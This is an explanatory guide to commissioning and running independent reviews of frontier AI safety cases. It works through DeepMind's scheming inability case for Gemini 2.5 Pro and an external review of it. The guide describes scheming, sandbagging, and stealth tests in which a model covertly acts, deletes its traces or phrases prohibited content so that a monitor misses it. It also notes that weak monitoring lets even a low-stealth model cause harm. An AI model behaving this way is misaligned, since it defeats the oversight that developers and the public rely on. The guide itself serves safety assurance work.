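# How to run an independent review of an AI safety case and report it to different readers

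## What a safety case claims and what a reviewer is asked to judge

A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies in nuclear power, rail and aviation have written safety cases for decades, often to persuade a board or a regulator before a major decision, such as whether to build or license something. Since about 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In an independent review, after the case is written and before anyone decides on it, people who neither wrote it nor work for the developer judge whether its argument and evidence justify its conclusion.

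*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The older practice in energy and transport was to show that a design followed the rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces doubts about that practice to accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, since a company could follow every rule without assessing the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case approach, a system counts as unsafe until its developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe. The argument has to be about outcomes, not just process, so a developer that used the best available tests must also explain why passing them means that the risk is acceptable.

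Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for an imaginary frontier model, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope includes who can use the model, which safeguards are running, and how much the model may improve before the developer has to write a new case.

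### A small example

Imagine a manufacturer that wants to show that small children cannot get at the pills in its bottles. Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) is a notation that splits a safety case into claims, the arguments that join them, and the evidence beneath them. In CAE the manufacturer's case might look like this:

- Top-level claim: in a home where the parents keep the bottle on a high shelf, a child under five cannot get the pills.
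- Claim about what it takes: to get the pills, a child must both reach the shelf and open the cap.
- Claim about the child: a child under five either cannot reach the shelf or cannot open the cap.
- Argument: if getting the pills takes both abilities and the child lacks one of them, the child cannot get the pills.
- Evidence: fifty children under five each spent ten minutes with a closed bottle, and none of them opened it.

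The trial is a proxy task, which stands in for a capability that nobody can measure directly. The manufacturer cares about what a determined child does in a kitchen over many months, but the trial covers only ten minutes in a test room. So the case also needs an argument for why failure in the test room is a good guide to failure at home.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence. This case has several. A grandparent might leave the bottle open, and then a child needs neither ability. The caps in the trial were new, and caps loosen with use. The children in the trial may have been bored and not really tried. The open bottle is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think that a claim is false. The boredom is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the trial as evidence that children can't open the cap, though that claim may well be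 true.

The manufacturer can answer a defeater, for instance by repeating the trial with worn caps, or it can narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies. If it can do neither, it can assess the remaining risk, state it openly and accept it. The defeater then becomes a residual doubt, but it remains a defeater if the manufacturer only mentions it.

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The pill argument is valid, but a small change of wording would make it invalid. Suppose the premise about what a child must do to get the pills were instead "a child who can reach the shelf and open the cap can get the pills". This is almost certainly true and sounds like the original premise. But a child's failure to open the cap would no longer prove that the child can't get the pills, because there may be another way to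 get them.

An argument is sound if it is logically valid and its premises are true. With the careless grandparent in the house, the original argument is still logically valid but no longer sound. The distinction affects how a reviewer spends time, because a reviewer can check logical validity from the text alone but needs facts about the actual kitchen to judge soundness.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

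In May 2025 Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which contains a safety case with much the same structure as the pill bottle example. It covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and addresses scheming, a model's covert pursuit of objectives that its developer did not intend.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by a part-time team of six people outside the company. The team used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and examining safety cases until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They praised the DeepMind case as unusually explicit about its structure, but found gaps they considered important for any decision to deploy.

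Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind make the top-level claim that a model X, used in a deployment Y, "could not cause severe harm" even if its goals were misaligned with its developer's. X and Y are placeholders. The evidence is about particular models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the deployment is internal, meaning use by the company's own staff. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Barrett and colleagues argue that the model is not capable enough to do severe harm even with bad goals. They do not try to show that its goals are acceptable, which is much harder to prove.

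The argument has two branches. The first, called the necessity branch here, is that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to act against the overseers' wishes without their noticing. Situational awareness, as DeepMind describes it, includes knowing facts about language models and the setting a model is running in, using those facts to get things done, and seeking out more of them.

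DeepMind's paper supports the stealth requirement with an analogy to employees. The argument is that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If the company oversees an AI model at least as well as it oversees its staff, the model would need the stealth of those most skilled people to get away with severe harm. For the situational-awareness requirement, the paper appeals to expert consensus and cites two earlier works on how a misaligned model might deceive its trainers.

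The inability branch contains the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth or lacks sufficient situational awareness. Either deficiency would be enough for the argument, but DeepMind offered test results for both.

There were five stealth evaluations. In one, the model had to take a covert opportunity and then alter or delete the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. The model's scores were compared with those of human participants. There were also eleven situational awareness evaluations. Most placed the model as an agent on a Linux machine and gave it a task it could not finish without noticing something about its own setup, such as a limit in a configuration file. These results were compared with a threshold pass rate.

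Write $H$ for severe harm, $T$ for top human-level stealth and $A$ for the required situational awareness. The case then comes down to

$$H \rightarrow (T \wedge A), \qquad \neg T \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

That inference is logically valid if each letter has the same meaning everywhere it appears. If "sufficient" awareness in the inability branch were a higher bar than "basic" awareness in the necessity branch, a model could have basic awareness without having sufficient awareness, and the conclusion would no longer follow. Most of a reviewer's work, though, is judging the premises. The reviewer has to decide whether severe harm requires both abilities, and whether poor performance on sixteen proxy tasks shows that a model lacks either one.

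DeepMind itself raises several defeaters. A model might have another superhuman skill, such as coding, that lets it do harm in ways its overseers cannot follow. It might act too fast for people to keep up. Economic pressure might lead a developer to oversee its models less strictly than it oversees its staff. The human baselines were few and noisy. And the model might have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the evaluations.

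The argument was also meant to cover only the model's immediate successors within about four months. On a plain reading, it had already expired when the external review appeared in April 2026. It is still a good example to learn from because both the argument and a detailed outside review are public.

Barrett and colleagues use "validity" in three senses. When they check the logic of each step, it means logical validity. When they say the final report should contain a recommendation on the "validity of the safety case", it covers everything, including the evidence. They also write of the duration of a case's validity, meaning how long it holds. A board member who reads "the reviewers found the case valid" could take it in any of these ways, and the mistake could be serious, because a logically valid case may rest on false premises. It is safer to write "logical validity" for the logic and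 "verdict" for the reviewers' overall judgement of whether the case supports its conclusion. The validity report is the final report that states the verdict and the reasons for it.

An unfavourable verdict means that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, but the system may still be safe. Even if the pill trial was badly run, children may be unable to open the cap. Barrett and colleagues say their counter-arguments aim to show only that DeepMind's case does not justify its conclusion in the strong form stated, not that severe harm will occur. The decision-maker chooses how to respond to the verdict. In the sequence that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer produces the case, a reviewer examines it and a decision-maker acts on it, although a regulator may do both the reviewing and the deciding.

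### Why outsiders, and what they do that others do not

One of the two reasons Barrett and colleagues give for wanting outside reviewers is confirmation bias. People who have designed a system and its tests tend to notice the evidence that fits what they already believe, and a team can grow so used to a weak assumption that nobody sees it any more. To counter this, Barrett and colleagues adopt an approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which the reviewer tries to show that the system is not safe to deploy.

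The other reason is conflicting incentives. A developer that writes its own safety case also stands to gain from releasing the product, and holding back can put it at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that when OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026, it cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause in training and testing as a reason for common standards. An internal review team can reduce confirmation bias if its members did not take part in the original work, but it can do much less about incentives because the same company pays its members.

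There are also arguments against outside review. Buhl and colleagues point out that regulators have far less access to information about AI systems than the developers do, and the same is surely true of most other outsiders. A reviewer will therefore sometimes raise a doubt that an engineer could quickly settle. Barrett and colleagues worry that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing their safety cases. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and cite critics who think they give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. Barrett and colleagues' evidence that outside review is worth having is mainly the list of problems their own review found. That list is decent evidence that outsiders can find problems, but it doesn't show whether finding them makes anyone safer.

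Reviewing a safety case is easy to confuse with independent evaluation and compliance auditing. For the pill bottle, an independent evaluator would run the trial again with fifty other children. A compliance auditor would check that the manufacturer tested fifty children, as its policy requires. The reviewer of the safety case asks whether ten minutes with a closed bottle is any guide to what happens in a kitchen, and whether a child could get to the pills without opening the cap. The top-level claim can be false even if the second group of children also fails to open the bottle and the manufacturer fully complied with its policy.

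Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI companies have mostly used outside evaluators to assess what models can do and to find safety loopholes the companies missed. The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026 are largely of this kind. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR, which has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

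The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of these assessments as "complementing our safety cases". That is about right, because an assessor with access to training data can produce evidence that a reviewer reading a paper could not. But assessment and review overlap. Apollo's work starts from four stated claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, and testing a stated claim is partly a review of an argument. Barrett and colleagues also think that in the strongest form of review, the reviewers would run evaluations themselves.

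A compliance audit checks a company against its own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes such policies as protocols that leading developers intend to use to keep the risks of their models at an acceptable level. It notes that early policies included an intention to explore having third parties or boards oversee whether the company carries out the policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that explains how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. An auditor could check each practice in a document like that, but the audit would not settle whether the practices are enough. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must justify the company's framework as well as show that the company kept to it. If the framework permits release below some capability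 threshold, the case must explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough.

### How far developers use safety cases now

Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Researchers at the institute have since published templates and sketches, including one for the argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. A sketch shows what an argument could look like without committing anyone to its conclusion.

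On September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, it wrote, the documentation would meet the standard of a safety case. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

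The wording was firmer by November 18, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced, alongside a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use and from there to release. The proposal for industry-wide limits followed twelve days later. Under this proposal, developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, which would apply the burden of proof of a safety case to the whole industry.

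OpenAI's September guidelines call for insiders to review safety cases. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should examine the safety case for a training run, and each should have the power to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These are serious internal checks. Most outside reviewers will never have a veto, and the performance reviews may improve managers' incentives. But everyone involved still works for the company that wants the model trained.

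The guidelines also cover only training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment, so they leave out the setting that DeepMind's case was about. Feakins and colleagues would object to separating training from deployment. They think a safety case should follow a system from the start of development until its retirement, and that AI researchers have too often written cases that begin only when the model is finished and argue that testing found nothing bad. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written at the end to confirm a decision that the company has in effect already made.

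## Commissioning the review: question, team, access and time

An outside review can also turn into paper safety if nobody has said which decision it is meant to inform. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues report that at the start they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had only published it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that it played some part in the decision. But DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Each member of the team listed DeepMind's possible purposes, and the combined list had fourteen entries, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. The team chose to apply the standard for a deployment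 decision, which is much stricter than the standard for a research paper, and much of their criticism depends on that choice.

A commissioned team can avoid this guesswork by agreeing terms of reference, a short document on what the review is for and how it will run. The commissioner is whoever orders the review. An intended reader is a person or body expected to make a decision or form a belief on the strength of the report. These may be different people. Suppose that the manufacturer of the pill bottle pays for a review because a pharmacy chain wants one before it stocks the bottle. The terms might be:

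- Commissioner: the manufacturer.
- Decision: whether the chain will sell the bottle from March.
- Intended reader: the chain's head of product safety, who knows a lot about bottles but has never read a safety case.
- Standard: no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.
- Version: the final safety case of 1 December, for the cap now in production.
- Stopping: the team stops and reports if the manufacturer has not supplied the trial records by 10 January. Otherwise it reports by 1 February.

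Without the line about the reader, the team would probably write for the manufacturer, who wants to know how to improve the cap, rather than for the chain, which wants to know whether to sell the bottle.

The team also needs to know what kind of fault it is looking for. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2021) gives regulators a detailed method for assessing the safety case for a change to a service. The person planning the assessment has to balance several aims: finding as many errors as possible, finding the most serious ones, checking the inferences, and gaining confidence in the predicted safety performance. These aims lead to different reviews. A team looking for the most serious error in DeepMind's case might spend most of its time on the claim that severe harm requires top human-level stealth, while a team looking for as many errors as possible would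 go through every box in the diagram.

The amount of rigour is harder to settle. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) is written for independent safety assessors (ISAs), who do this work in older industries. The working group wants rigour to rise with the chance that the safety case contains errors that matter for safety, and with the worst risk that the system could pose. It warns assessors not to use the risk that the safety case claims. A case with a bad mistake may report a tiny risk, and an assessor who relied on that figure would do a light review and miss the mistake.

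The working group's warning signs include novel technology, complexity, weak regulation and developers with little experience of similar systems. Long experience can also be a warning sign, because it breeds complacency. Frontier AI has most of these features, so a light review would be hard to justify. CAA concedes that nobody yet properly understands how to turn such factors into a plan, and leaves this to the planner's expert judgement.

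### Who orders the review

When a developer commissions the review, the reviewers can see documents that the public can't and can question the engineers. Barrett and colleagues consider METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports the closest work to their own, but say one difference is that they had limited contact with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classes analysing safety cases as "holistic review", in which an assessor follows the reasoning from test results to the decision to deploy. The Forum recommends allowing enough time for thorough analysis and repeated feedback between reviewers and developers.

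Those are good conditions for a review. But the Forum also describes developers as deciding when to involve an assessor and how deeply. A developer with that much control can get a favourable report without anyone being dishonest. For example, it could ask whether DeepMind's sixteen evaluations were well run and leave out whether severe harm requires stealth.

DeepMind did not set the question for Barrett and colleagues. The company clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project began, and it had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In between, the team worked from published documents. This gave them freedom, but it also meant they often couldn't tell whether DeepMind had never done an analysis or had just not published it. They write that they had no access to the safety engineering documents they expected to see, if those documents exist. A decision-maker should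 therefore read "the case lacks a hazard analysis" as a finding about the published case, and ask the company for any unpublished analysis.

In a second example, from September 2026, outside reviewers used public evidence to check Anthropic's judgement that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed it. They suspected that one automated test had given the model too small a budget to show what it could do, but they needed more information to be certain. Anthropic could settle that doubt by running the test again with a larger budget. The reliability of a review based on public evidence depends on what the company chooses to publish. The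 reviewers wanted a third party to have all the non-public data behind such judgements, along with answers to follow-up questions.

A regulator can require the decision to wait for the review. CAA describes arrangements in which the authority must review the safety case if the risk of a change exceeds set criteria, and the service provider may not make the change until the authority approves it. Lower-risk changes can go ahead without the authority's review, but the provider must still have a valid safety case.

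Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces licence conditions that require operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to arrange periodic reviews of their cases. ONR accepts that operators will organise independent challenge in different ways, but each should be able to show how it satisfied itself that its approach is appropriate. An AI regulator could review cases itself or make developers prove that their outside review is serious.

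A regulator can have legal power and still lack expertise. CAA writes for trained staff who already know the system and its field. An AI regulator would have to find such people, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. For a high-stakes deployment, the best arrangement is probably one in which a regulator or another body that will rely on the report sets the question, the developer must give the team what it needs, and the team belongs to neither.

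### Independence

The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011) says an assessor is independent enough if nothing might affect their ability to judge impartially or call that ability into question. Read strictly, this would exclude almost everyone with relevant experience, but the working group accepts that companies hire assessors to reassure themselves, their customers or a regulator, so an assessor can be paid by the developer. It also cites IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, which requires a degree of independence that depends on how much safety relies on the system. A commissioner can make payment less dependent on the verdict by fixing the fee in advance and paying it in full even if the team stops early or reports unfavourably.

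Earlier advice to the developer is a more serious problem. An assessor who tells a company how to fill a gap in its evidence has an interest in that advice working. The ISA Working Group therefore wants assessors to point out the gap and a separate consultant to help fill it. Assessors can still give generic guidance, especially early in a project, and should put any advice in writing.

AI companies will find this separation hard to keep because so few organisations do the work. The Frontier Model Forum describes a service it calls supplementation, in which outside experts design tests for a developer's internal use. If the same experts later reviewed a safety case that relied on those tests, they would be assessing tests they had designed.

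An assessor that studies frontier models may also depend on the developer for access to future models, and may worry that a harsh report will end that access. The commissioner can reduce that worry by agreeing access for several reviews at once. The report should disclose who paid for the review, what earlier work the reviewers did for the developer and what access they hope to keep. The ISA Working Group adds that the client may comment on a report before the assessor finalises it but may not veto it or require changes. The terms of reference should also state who may publish the report.

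Barrett and colleagues had no privileged access that they could lose, but they did have a connection to the method they used. Robin Bloomfield, one of the two creators of Assurance 2.0, is a co-author, and they conclude that the method worked well. Readers therefore have reason to treat that praise with some caution. The connection matters less for the faults they report in DeepMind's case, since anyone can check those against the published text.

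### Choosing and training the team

Barrett and colleagues recommend choosing the leader first. The leader should be the most experienced member, probably someone who has already worked with the safety case framework in use. The leader then picks the other members to suit the claims in the case. For DeepMind's case, the team would need at least one person who has built and run AI evaluations, to judge the sixteen proxy tasks. It would also need someone who understands how companies oversee their staff, because the stealth requirement depends on an analogy with employees.

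The actual team of six had expertise in system safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations. Some members had never worked on a safety case before. For a team like that, Barrett and colleagues suggest a course of preparation:

1. The leader collects background material on safety case standards and any regulations that apply.
2. Each member studies it alone, and the team then meets to settle a common understanding.
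3. An outside specialist in the method runs a workshop, answers questions and goes through examples of earlier reviews.
4. The team reviews a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, and compares its methods and results with theirs.

The practice case is the most useful of these steps, because a new team otherwise has no way of knowing how much it misses. The first team's findings are an imperfect check, since that team may have missed things too. Experienced reviewers can skip most of this preparation.

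There is a little evidence that experience helps. When the six team members first read DeepMind's case, those with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance spotted more of the problems straight away. Barrett and colleagues call the correlation clear, but six people are too few to be confident in it.

The ISA Working Group divides competence into knowledge of the system, knowledge of the setting in which people will use it, and knowledge of the arguments and evidence typical of safety cases. The plan has to show that the assessors have all three or explain how specialists will fill the gaps, including foreseeable ones such as a retirement or maternity leave. For frontier AI, a team of AI researchers is most likely to lack knowledge of the setting, such as how an engineer at Google gets a change approved.

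### What to ask for

Most items in the following list are ones Barrett and colleagues think reviewers should obtain, though they lacked many of them themselves. A risk pathway is a way the deployed system could cause the harm in question. Criticality is how much rigour a case must show, based on the severity of the harm, exposure to it and the ability to control it.

- Purpose: the decision the case supports, the risks it covers, and how it fits with the developer's other safety cases.
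- Safety property: a definition of the harm that the case rules out, and the reason for drawing the line there.
- System: whether "the model" means a language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.
- Setting: which employees use the system, what they use it for, and who oversees them and it.
- Hazard work: how the developer identified hazards, estimated risks and derived safety requirements from them.
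- Risk pathways and criticality: the developer's own analysis of both.
- Doubts: which defeaters remain, why the developer accepts them, and which parts of the case it considers weakest.
- Expiry: how long the case holds, and what observed behaviour would end it sooner.

CAA adds proof that the developer's own people reviewed the case and authorised its release, and a list of any evidence that does not exist yet, with a plan for producing it. For the tests, the Frontier Model Forum mentions scoring rules, statistical methods and the thresholds behind the decision.

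Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to form their own view of the risk pathways, the criticality and the weakest parts of the case before they see the developer's. The leader can collect the documents containing the developer's view at the start and hold them back until the team has formed its own.

The access the team needs depends on what it has to judge. It can check the logic of an argument from the text alone. To judge whether the tests measure the right thing, it needs the test designs and the reasons behind them. Repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts. Designing new tests usually takes much more time with the model. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to provide only the minimum information necessary and to protect training data and model weights. It also expects assessors to prove that they can keep information secure before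 they receive any.

Such limits are reasonable because details of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. But if the developer alone decides what is necessary, the reviewers can't know whether they are missing a document that matters. Barrett and colleagues propose that the developer state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. They think more critical decisions should require more access. The terms of reference can then name each withheld item and the claim that depends on it, so that nobody later assumes the claim was checked.

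### How long it takes

Each of the six reviewers of DeepMind's case spent about one day a week on it for three months, which Barrett and colleagues put at about four person-months in total. The structured part of the review took six weeks. This work covered one round, in which the reviewers responded to the case but the developer had not yet answered. A second round would take more time, though probably less than the first, since the team would already know the case.

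A three-month review would have used up most of the four months that DeepMind's argument was meant to last, even if it had started on the first day. In principle, the same six people working full time could do the same number of days' work in under three weeks. But some steps have to follow others, and a developer may take days to answer a question. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster cycle is possible.

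For reviews on a tight schedule, the ISA Working Group recommends a plan that gives firm dates for the client to hand over documents, lists everything else that depends on the client, and allows for delays and holidays. Assessors should informally warn the client as soon as they see a potentially serious problem, because a bad finding in the last week leaves no time to change the system or the case. The plan also needs a way to raise a safety concern with someone above the assessors' usual contacts. Safety takes priority if the schedule conflicts with doing an adequate assessment.

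A team that reads drafts can raise problems months earlier, but the working group insists that the assessment applies to the final version and that work on drafts only informs it. An AI developer might keep training a system while the team assesses the final text of the system's safety case, so the terms should identify the versions of both the model and the document.

### When to stop

Before CAA assessors judge whether a change is safe, they check whether the safety case is fit to assess. They begin with simple checks of whether the case makes a clear overall claim of safety, whether the provider has reviewed it internally, and whether it looks finished. If the provider hasn't prepared the case properly, the assessor stops there and goes straight to the report.

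Otherwise the assessor reads on to understand the change, without yet disputing the provider's account of it, and then takes a first look at the scope and the safety analyses. The assessor can stop at the end of this phase for reasons that include significant errors or omissions, a badly identified scope, missing mandatory topics and inadequate safety analyses. The provider first gets a chance to resolve some of these problems in discussion. The assessor can also stop later, but only with a clear reason to reject the case.

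DeepMind's case would probably not have got past this phase. It has a clear overall claim, but it does not define severe harm or the system's boundaries, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across Google. Barrett and colleagues write that if they had been in close contact with the company, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing material before spending more time. Instead, they defined severe harm, modelled the system, worked out risk pathways and assessed the criticality themselves.

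Rejecting an incomplete case early saves the reviewers' time and leaves the burden of proof with the developer. It also keeps reviewers from supplying half of the case and then assessing their own work. Their additions may be wrong, too. If the team assumes that the model has access to Google's production systems and it doesn't, the pathways that start from that access are worthless.

On the other hand, an early rejection is useful only if the developer will respond to it. DeepMind had not submitted its paper to this team and had no obligation to send a better one, so rejecting it early would have produced little more than a short list of omissions. By carrying on, the team found faults that better documentation would not have fixed, such as historical accidents that count against the claim about stealth. Barrett and colleagues also found that doing some of the analysis themselves gave them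 a deeper understanding of the case. Even a developer who does respond to a quick rejection may spend weeks producing the missing documents and then learn in the next round that the main argument fails.

Only the developer can know the decision, the boundary of the system and who uses it. If these are missing and the developer will not supply them by the agreed date, a commissioned team should stop and report that it could not assess the case. Outsiders can work out risk pathways and criticality for themselves. Reviewers should analyse these even if the developer has already done so, as a check on the developer's version, and can do this while they wait for the documents.

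## Separate first reads and the division of work

A first read is a reviewer's separate reading of the whole case, with doubts written down before any discussion. Every member of the team does one before the leader divides up the work. Barrett and colleagues recommend it because it helps to avoid groupthink and makes it more likely that the team covers the whole case. The steps are simple:

1. The leader sends everyone the same version of the case, a deadline and a short form to fill in. By now the team should know the safety case method. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had finished studying it the week before.
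2. Each member reads the case alone from start to finish and writes down every doubt, without trying to settle any of them. A reader who stops to work through one doubt properly may never get to the last third of the case.
3. Each member also writes down whether the case looks complete. This is a separate question because someone who is looking for mistakes in a text can easily fail to notice what is missing from it.
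4. Everyone sends their form to the leader before talking to anyone about the case.
5. The leader merges the forms into one list.
6. The leader triages the list, which means sorting the doubts by how urgent they are and who could settle them, and assigns them.

Readers should record on the form which part of the case each doubt concerns, why it might matter and what would settle it. For the pill bottle, a reader might write: "My doubt is about the evidence. The trial used new caps, and caps loosen with use. A trial with worn caps would settle this."

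The leader can merge entries if the same evidence would answer them. If a second reader of the pill bottle case writes "what about old bottles?", the leader can merge the two entries, because a trial with worn caps would answer both. A doubt about whether the children were bored is also about the trial, but using worn caps wouldn't answer it, so it should stay separate. The leader should keep each reader's original words under the merged entry in case the summary loses something.

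At triage, most doubts go to a workstream, a defined part of the review assigned to one or more reviewers. Of the rest, some are questions the developer could answer in a sentence, and others are plainly mistaken, so the leader can close them with a written reason. Doubts that could overturn the conclusion on their own should come first, even if only one person raised them.

### What the first read of DeepMind's case found

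All six reviewers could tell from the first read that DeepMind's case was incomplete. Barrett and colleagues also report that their pooled first lists already contained many of the problems they later worked out in detail. Experience helped, but the team needed the combined list to see so many problems at the outset.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the first read caught most of the problems. The leader uses the first doubts to design the workstreams, so the team tends to investigate the problems it has already noticed. It is less likely to look later in the review for a problem that nobody saw in the first week.

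At the end of the project, the team went back to the original list and found four significant points that it had not developed during the six-week structured review:

- Propensity: the case focuses on whether the model is capable of scheming and not on how inclined it is to scheme.
- Partial capability: the case assumes that a model either can scheme or can't, but a model might be able to do it only in part.
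- Monitoring: a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- Type of argument: the text presents an inability argument, but its discussion of human oversight suggests a control argument, in which safeguards stop a model that tries to do harm.

The doubt about monitoring challenges a central claim of the case, DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. If a team at Google barely checks what its model does, even a model with poor stealth might do serious damage. The doubt about the type of argument affects what evidence the case needs. Tests of the model might be enough for an inability argument, but a control argument also needs tests of the oversight. Barrett and colleagues write that they might have developed these points further with more time.

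### Does separate reading work better?

The DeepMind team never tried reading the case as a group, so its experience can't show that separate reading is better. The closest experiments come from software inspection, in which several people look for faults in a design, a specification or code. They usually work alone first and then hold a meeting.

*An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) describes two studies at AT&T that seem to contradict each other. In 1993 Lawrence Votta reported that only about 5% of the faults found in a set of design inspections first came up at the meeting. But Porter, Siy and colleagues studied more than 100 code inspections and found that, on average, 33% of the faults first came up at the meeting. Many of those meetings produced nothing new, while in some the figure was as high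 as 80%.

One possible explanation is that people used their time alone differently. Some AT&T developers said they searched for faults before the meeting, while others read the code only to become familiar with it and left the search for the meeting. McCarthy and colleagues reread the field notes from the code inspections, and for 40% of the inspections they could work out how the new faults had come up. Only 30% of the gains grew out of a visible group discussion. Many of the others may have come up simply because people were looking at the code a second time.

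An experiment tested this idea with 21 graduate students in teams of three. Some teams searched for faults alone and then met. Others read the document alone without taking notes and did all their searching at the meeting. A third set searched alone twice and never met. The teams that searched alone twice found 46% of the known faults, compared with 23% for those that searched alone and then met, and 19% for those that searched only at the meeting.

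These differences are large, but they come from only 13 inspections, and McCarthy and colleagues call the results preliminary. The second search alone seemed to find more than a meeting did for one of the two documents, but the results for the other were inconclusive. In a later run, 27 professional developers also found more faults without meetings.

Meetings can also lose faults that reviewers found alone. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, measured this with 18 professional developers at Lucent, who worked in teams of three. Each person had two hours alone with a specification, and then the team met for up to two hours. On average, the meetings added 5.0% of the known faults and lost 6.7%. A fault counted as lost if somebody had written it down alone but it never reached the team's report. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may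 have talked the reviewer out of it, or that the reviewer may have forgotten it or been unable to reconstruct it.

The meetings lost about as many faults as they found, and the net loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Porter and Votta's 5.0% gain is not comparable to Votta's 5%, because it is a share of all the known faults in the document, including those nobody found. Their teams found only about a quarter of the known faults, so roughly a fifth of the faults they reported came up first at the meeting.

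Johnson and Tjahjono, in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (1998), compared reviews with and without meetings in 24 groups of three. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects. They were significantly better at reducing false positives (reported defects that turn out not to be defects), and the participants preferred them. Porter and Johnson had independently run experiments on this question, and in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997) they reanalysed both sets of data in the same way. The results were similar in many ways, but there were some differences that they thought deserved further study.

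Research on brainstorming also supports working separately at first. The usual experiment compares a group that talks with the same number of people who work alone and then pool their ideas, and the people working alone usually produce more ideas. In a talking group, only one person can speak at a time, some people keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and others let their colleagues do the work. But people working alone duplicate each other's efforts. In work on evaluating user interfaces, people who could see each other's entries on a screen, but couldn't discuss them, duplicated less than people who worked separately.

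This evidence is a limited guide for a team reviewing a safety case. The specifications in the experiments by McCarthy, Porter and Votta were 24 and 31 pages long, and the researchers had a list of the faults in each. Nobody has such a list for DeepMind's case, and many doubts about it are matters of judgement, which discussion may help with more than it helps with finding a mistake in a table. Still, the experiments give fairly good support for having reviewers search alone and write down their doubts before anyone meets. They also suggest that the meeting should mainly be used to check whether each doubt is real. The leader should not let a doubt drop off the list just because nobody spoke up for it.

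### General reading and specialised reading

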